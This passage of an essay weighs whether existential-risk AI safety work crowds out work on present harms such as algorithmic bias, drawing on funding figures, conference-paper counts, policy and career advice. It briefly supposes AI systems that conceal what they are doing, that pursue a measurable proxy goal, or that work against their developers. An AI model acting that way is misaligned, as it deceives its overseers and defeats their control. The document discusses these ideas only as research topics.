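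However, the participants did not have to prioritize one kind of harm over the other. They could rate both nine out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited sitting days. The participants were not choosing careers either, and a computer science student could finish the survey as worried about biased hiring software as before and still apply to an alignment team. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, takes the experiments as evidence against the claim that existential risk distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

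Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, though ChatGPT was also making people more curious about AI in general. Extinction may also not hold the public's attention long enough to crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

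### Laws, summits and company thresholds

In 2023 some critics predicted that extinction would take over AI policy. That May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. President Biden's executive order on AI in October was an early test of the prediction, and it also dealt with bias, privacy, fraud and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that same month that stressing hypothetical dangers would draw legislators away from existing ones, but she called the order quite comprehensive.

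The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, was a better example for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Because a summit's agenda is short, the focus on existential risk left less room for bias, but it reduced overall work on bias only if those other bodies did less as a result. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its provisions on both bias and dangerous models.

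Over a longer period, AI ethics has done rather well in policy. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit it with "unusual success" for such a young policy field, since the great majority of government documents on AI strategy include large sections on ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, criticize major international reports on AI safety for concentrating on technical control and existential risk and largely neglecting bias. But they also say that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics ignores long-term catastrophe. These omissions look more like the result of two groups writing separate documents than of one displacing the other.

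Present harms are most obviously missing from the safety frameworks of the companies that build the most capable models. These frameworks set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that they concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception, since it refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Under most of the others, a company that found its model treated Black job applicants worse would have made no commitment to hold it back.

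This is neglect, but not yet crowding out, because the frameworks didn't replace earlier ones that covered discrimination, and discrimination law still binds an employer who uses the model. The danger is that legislators will treat the companies' list of risks as complete. Silva and Oduro cite California's and New York's 2025 measures on frontier models as signs that political aims have shifted in that direction. But California also passed a law that autumn on companion chatbots, which concerns people who use them now. Neither Silva and Oduro nor Roytburg and Miller name a measure against present harms that failed because lawmakers were occupied with extinction risk. Such a case would be much better evidence of crowding out than the contents of a summit programme.

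### A widening gap in money

The funding gap has grown considerably since 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a dozen other funders, including the OpenAI Foundation, with an expected $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, with $200 million. The expected totals for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, but many of the figures are guesses, and the list counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

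The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. It promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year (Omidyar Network, 2025). According to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026), DAIR was among nine organisations that each received $500,000 in the first round of grants.

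On these figures, existential-risk work gets about eighteen times as much money as work on present harms. No plausible correction would close that gap, but the ratio is very rough because Humanity AI's money also has to cover education and the arts, and the comparison omits university posts, government research grants and whatever else the foundations spend on present harms. Manifund's list also includes some money that isn't for existential risk, such as the part of the OpenAI Foundation's programme that deals with the effects of AI on young people.

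To show crowding out, a critic would have to show where the larger sum spent on existential risk would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and those causes seem more likely to receive that money than work on algorithmic discrimination does. The foundations that fund AI ethics have continued to do so. Ford gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the wave of extinction warnings. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, and Humanity AI made a larger pledge two years later.

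Funding for work on present harms has grown in absolute terms, and there is no sign that existential-risk funders took it over. It might have grown faster without them, or more slowly if alarm about AI helped persuade older foundations to spend on it too. A direct trade-off is most likely to show up within a funder that pays for both kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, can't spend the same dollar on defences against engineered pandemics and on protecting teenagers who use chatbots. As of November 2026, it had not published a list of those grants.

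### Recruits

Coefficient Giving says that it is limited more by staff time than by money, and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. So if existential-risk work and present-harms work compete, they probably compete for people.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and credits much of the growth to deliberate recruitment and training. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds much of this recruitment and training says the team's job is to increase the amount of talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes. The team has supported university groups, training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot Impact, and 80,000 Hours itself.

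Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. Web forums and career advice bring people in. Forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions then give them shared questions and some standing for answering them. Funding speeds this up, as it did in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of the community's projects before his exchange went bankrupt.

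Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined undergraduate who is interested in the ethical consequences of technology, joins a student club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a company. AI ethics might have lost just such a person. But the student is hypothetical, and real recruits might otherwise have gone into finance, ordinary software engineering or malaria prevention. American universities alone award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing each year, so AI safety could have recruited its thousand people without noticeably reducing the general supply. Far fewer technically trained people want to work on the social effects of AI, and nobody seems to know what share of them AI safety has recruited.

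### What the conference papers show

Silva and Oduro have the best figures on what researchers work on. They start from Wynter's argument that one part of humanity has passed itself off as the whole, and ask whose injuries count as catastrophes in AI safety. They gathered 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, and a second model checked in more detail those likely to be about ethics or safety. This left 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

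If safety had been taking places from ethics, the ethics share of accepted papers should have fallen as the safety share rose. In fact both grew:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

The conferences roughly tripled in size, which made room for much more work. But safety work grew much faster than ethics work and overtook it in 2025.

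The critics' case looks stronger at the seven mainstream machine learning and language processing conferences. Silva and Oduro say that ethics "fell to 4.2%" of papers there in 2025, against 6.4% for safety, but they don't say what it fell from. It almost certainly didn't fall from the 2020 level, which was more likely about 3%. The specialist ethics conferences accepted only 138 papers in 2020, and for the mainstream share to have been as high as 4.2% that year, barely a fifth of those papers could have been about ethics, which is implausible for conferences devoted to the subject. Any decline therefore began from a peak between 2020 and 2025, and ethics still had a larger mainstream share in 2025 than in 2020. A fall from a peak as safety research took off would be consistent with some crowding out, but also with researchers moving on to topics that large language models had made interesting.

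Silva and Oduro's figures are much stronger evidence for a different criticism, that safety researchers say little about people. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts, and the proportion hardly changed as the field grew. About 1% of safety papers use studies of people, and 0.4% audit a system. Just eight mention race, six of them only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety vocabulary.

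Few of the safety papers discuss race partly because Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on making highly capable systems secure against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because company frameworks use a similar one, but it means that a paper on racial bias in a language model normally counts as ethics. They acknowledge the problem and also report results that don't depend on how the papers were sorted. For example, about 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. The study used only titles and abstracts, so it will also have missed discussions of race in the body of papers.

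Several papers show that safety measures themselves, including toxic-language filters and alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. This finding doesn't depend on where one draws the line between safety and ethics. The researchers presented it as ethics, so someone who builds such a filter and reads only safety papers could easily miss it. That is a drawback of separating the two fields, even if neither has taken researchers from the other.

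The same data also suggest that work on extinction does not dominate the field. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about control (containing a model that may be working against its developers), scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, makes up 35%, and attacks on models and alignment training account for another 38%. The 1.3% understates concern about catastrophe, because that concern leads many people to work on interpretability and alignment. Much AI safety work also happens outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes as an intellectual ecosystem of its own, and Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports. But a student who joins the field as it appears at these conferences is much more likely to work on attacking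 models or examining their internals than on human extinction.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The fields are less separate than they look from co-authorship alone, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. That 58% is less striking given that the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

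Co-authorship can't show what people would have done otherwise. If researchers seldom work across the divide, AI safety probably isn't drawing many established ethics researchers away, and any competition is for students who haven't yet joined either field. The claim about people is the least tested of the four. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings about extinction distract the public, and the records of policy and grants contain no clear case in which existential-risk work took something from work on present harms, but nobody has run a comparable test on recruits. Training programmes make one possible because they turn away applicants who only just miss a place. A funder could compare those applicants' careers a few years later with the careers of people who only just got in. If many of the rejected applicants had gone to work on discrimination or surveillance, that would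 support the critics' claim.

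## How existential-risk career advisers and community builders reply

People who steer graduates towards existential-risk work defend their advice in two ways. Advisers at 80,000 Hours mostly say that work on extinction competes with work on present harms for a person's limited years, and probably does more good. Several academics, including one who was then running an existential-risk research centre, say that the two kinds of work share causes, methods or allies, so the choice is less stark than it seems. These views can be called "competing" and "complementary", though many people hold some of both.

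### A bet on AGI

Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, sets out the competing view for 80,000 Hours and answers eleven objections to it. One objection is that the real danger comes from current AI. Qureshi agrees that current systems do serious damage, citing racist and sexist bias, deepfake fraud, and chatbots that reportedly encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and says many people should work on these problems. But the dangers could grow as the systems improve, and Qureshi thinks far too few people are preparing for that. Qureshi also draws on the complementary view, arguing that methods for making models do what people want, or for finding out why they behave as they do, would probably also help stop today's systems from discriminating.

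Another objection is that nobody should build a career on a speculative story. Qureshi replies that being sure of doing some good is different from doing the most good you can expect to do, and that people who insist on certainty will miss the best opportunities. Someone who goes into AI safety may achieve nothing, Qureshi says, but the world will be better off if "some of us" take the chance. This is an argument about how a large group of people should divide up the work. It supports having some people work on present harms as much as it supports having some work on extinction, and a graduate can't use it to work out which group is short of people.

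Qureshi concedes to people who think another issue is bigger that it would be "arrogant" to claim certainty about the world's most pressing problems, and that not everybody should drop what they are doing. Qureshi still considers work on advanced AI "often a bet worth making", because AI could end human control of the future and would shape most other problems.

The case also relies on neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AGI, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 employees at the Nature Conservancy and more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Those are odd comparisons for someone choosing between two kinds of AI work. Present-harms work seems to get about an eighteenth as much money as existential-risk work, so neglectedness may well favour the auditor's work.

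80,000 Hours had already reorganised itself around this reasoning in 2025, when it announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It kept its old material online but planned little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and set a higher bar for listing such jobs. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. Staff would judge any new project by how much it would make AI go better, rather than how closely it was related to AI. A project on discrimination could pass that test, but the announcement's example of a neighbouring problem is biosecurity.

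One commenter from the effective altruism community was "deeply saddened" and wanted 80,000 Hours to move its AGI work to a sister organisation under another name. The commenter argued that the community couldn't easily replace a careers service that had spent thirteen years learning to advise people with different priorities, and that if AGI really was five years away, the world needed experts on pandemics and nuclear weapons whether or not those experts believed it. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent 80,000 Hours thought AI was. They also called work on existing suffering "incredibly valuable" and said the new strategy concerned only where the organisation should put its next efforts.

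Advisers who rank extinction first seldom attack work on present harms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with AI safety, found that calls for the other field to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. He adds that people in AI safety almost never complain about AI ethicists' work. However, they also have less to complain about because their field has more money.

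### What the arithmetic depends on

In the competing view, the expected benefit of a career is the reduction in extinction risk multiplied by the number of lives at stake, so it depends on how large that reduction is. As an invented example, suppose one person's career in AI safety cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that saves 80 lives in expectation. If the cut is one in ten billion, it saves 0.8 of a life.

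Suppose someone else spends a career auditing the algorithms that hospitals and insurers use, and stops 4,000 wrongful denials of care, one in 200 of which would have killed the patient. That saves 20 lives and gets another 3,980 people the treatment they needed. Counting only lives saved, the safety career does more good if it cuts the risk by more than one in 400 million.

Nobody can measure a cut that small, but forecasts give a rough idea of what it would take. Qureshi cites a 2022 tournament in which AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) put it at 0.38%. If 3,000 people together removed a tenth of the risk, using the lower figure, each would reduce the chance of extinction by an average of about one in eight million, which is equivalent to saving roughly 1,000 lives in expectation.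 A newcomer one-fiftieth as useful as the average colleague would still match the auditor.

The weak point is the made-up assumption that the field removes a tenth of the risk. If the whole field removes only one part in ten thousand, the average share falls to a single life. That changes the result much more than the eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters does. The possibility is worth taking seriously, because a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

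A safety career can also raise the risk, for instance by helping a company build more powerful models. If the original career has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one in a hundred million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected saving drops from 80 lives to 16, fewer than the auditor's 20.

The critics object to doing this calculation at all. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people. They point out that the probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, while the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts what they think. Putting the experts' guesses into a formula makes them look like measurements. The formula also favours whatever is easy to count, so it leaves out human dignity and justice, and it makes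 a political choice about priorities look neutral.

The critics are right that the probabilities are guesses. But a graduate who chooses the audit in order to save the most lives is also guessing that a safety career would achieve less than the break-even figure, and leaving that guess unstated doesn't make it any better. Much of their criticism also concerns calculations that include practically endless future generations. The calculations above include only people already alive, and Qureshi recommends tempering expected value with common sense.

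The question of who bears the harm is harder to dismiss. The calculation counts 20 patients the same whoever they are, although a tool that mostly turns away Black patients adds their deaths to a long history of worse treatment. Counting each of those deaths double would raise the auditor's total to 40, still below 80. Müller and Spielkamp would presumably refuse to do this, since they favour ethical views on which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. That is a powerful objection to a hospital that denies people care to save money, but it has less force against a graduate, who violates nobody's rights by taking a different job. Their complaint about who decides is stronger, because the patients had no part in choosing the numbers or in deciding to measure lives saved.

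### Common causes, methods and allies

The view that near- and long-term concerns about AI complement each other predates ChatGPT. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was wrong to treat them as disconnected. Policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems could affect what happens much later, and people working on today's problems could use forecasting from those focused on the long term. ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the argument came partly from the existential-risk side.

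Part of the trouble is that "long-term" can mean either that a system is far more advanced than today's or that its effects are far off. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) warns that people who confuse the two may neglect what current systems could do to society over decades. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed cooperating through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, a campaigner against police facial recognition and a researcher who fears permanent dictatorship could support the same limit on surveillance.

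The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that the field should cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. Their best example is that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams, conferences to accept both kinds of paper, and funders to consider research that never mentions catastrophe.

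Some people might worry that a broader field would neglect extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would still come first if it reduced harm the most, but not automatically, and they suspect it wouldn't come first. This answer is sensible, but it brings back the comparison that the complementary view was supposed to make less urgent. Someone still has to decide which work has more merit, and that decision is no easier within one field than between two.

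Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that the existential framing may put off people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn those who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, while the papers about existential risk fell in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour.

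Their method partly explains the result. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The search also ended in November 2023. The review shows that people can work on AI safety without working on extinction risk. But making a classifier more accurate on blurry photographs is quite different from addressing the injuries that Birhane and Gebru write about.

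Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect concerns about present harms and existential risk. In the usual "decisive" story, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" story, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. She imagines the year 2040, when fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they read can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

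One objection to the accumulative story is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is so tightly connected that trouble spreads everywhere, as it did with Covid-19. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and Covid is an awkward example because the world recovered. Still, the accumulative story can matter for careers even if it is unlikely, because any real chance of it coming true makes some work on surveillance and manipulation existential-risk work too.

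It would not cover every present harm. Kasirzadeh notes that some social risks have no existential implications, and a biased patient-selection tool seems unlikely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation. A decolonial critic would add that the patients should get help whether or not the harm to them adds to existential risk.

Müller and Spielkamp, who argue from the present-harms side, accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other. They also give their own account of how harms could accumulate, in which rights violations erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats. But they think collaboration fails once one side treats extinction as categorically more important, because that side's method will lead it to override the other's concerns whenever the two conflict.

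### New recruits or a new message?

Some supporters of a broader movement give Müller and Spielkamp reason to worry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article about winning over people outside the field, quotes John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. Sherman wants campaigners to seek out parents, people living near data centres and anyone else with a grievance against AI, but he describes their concerns as "side roads" leading to the main issue, existential risk. A parent who joined because of chatbots might fairly ask what will happen to that issue once campaigners are close to achieving their main goal.

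Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, raised the reverse worry, telling Transformer that a popular movement might end up dropping existential risk, which came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate anyway, and that organised groups will shape the result. Both sides have a reason to write down what they are agreeing to, as Stix and Maas suggested, before campaigning together.

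Hiring is a better test of whether anything has changed. In Transformer's earlier article on the field's insularity, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. This saves time but favours people already in the right social circles. Applications to the MATS training programme had risen about twentyfold in three years, so a lack of applicants isn't the obstacle.

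A few programmes recruit from outside those circles. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to work on AI safety and governance, and Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) is for Black people in either field. Such programmes can change who enters the field, but they will change what it works on only if the people they train get to choose projects and distribute money. For now, a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds most of the field. A grant from one of those donors for an audit that doesn't mention catastrophe would be better evidence of change than more invitations to join.

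### Three jobs

The differences matter most when someone has job offers to compare. For example, a graduate might be choosing between auditing a health algorithm that hospitals already use, doing interpretability research at an AI company, and working on policy about autonomous weapons and concentrated power.

The audit has the most visible results, since an auditor can check, as Obermeyer's team did, whether a fix has worked. An adviser who holds the competing view would approve but would usually rank the audit last, because it does little about extinction. One who holds the complementary view would rate it higher. The tool in that study judged medical need by past spending, a small example of alignment researchers' fear that a system will pursue a measurable goal instead of the one people care about. Choosing a better target fixed most of the problem, but that may not help with a system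 that conceals what it is doing, so the best reason to take the audit job is that it helps patients.

Interpretability seems the natural choice for someone worried about extinction, and Qureshi is right that the same methods could expose discrimination. But they will do so only if someone at the company looks for it, and most company safety frameworks set no threshold for discrimination. Existential-risk researchers also disagree about the value of interpretability work. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had called the surge of interest in one popular branch of interpretability "misguided", and that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its own work on it. About a third of safety papers are already on interpretability, so one more researcher may add little. 80,000 Hours itself lists working at an AI company as a role in which people can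 do a lot of accidental harm. Gebru would probably object to the job because of the employer alone.

The rankings overlap most on policy. Qureshi lists the danger that a small group with a vast AI workforce could seize power, and the present-harms critics want to curb the power of the companies that would supply that workforce. Kasirzadeh argues that surveillance and military AI can both contribute to a catastrophe that accumulates over time. Decolonial writers have a further reason to care about autonomous weapons, since people in conflict zones are likely to face them first.

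The allies could still disagree about whom the rules should protect. A decolonial campaigner who remembered that the Google employees' letter left out people abroad would want to settle that before joining.

Policy work doesn't suit everyone, and a graduate with technical skills may still have to choose between the audit and the AI company. The choice depends mostly on how much the graduate could reduce the risk of extinction, and on whether the company would use the research to make its models safer or just to sell more of them. Someone who is doubtful on both counts has good reason to take the audit.
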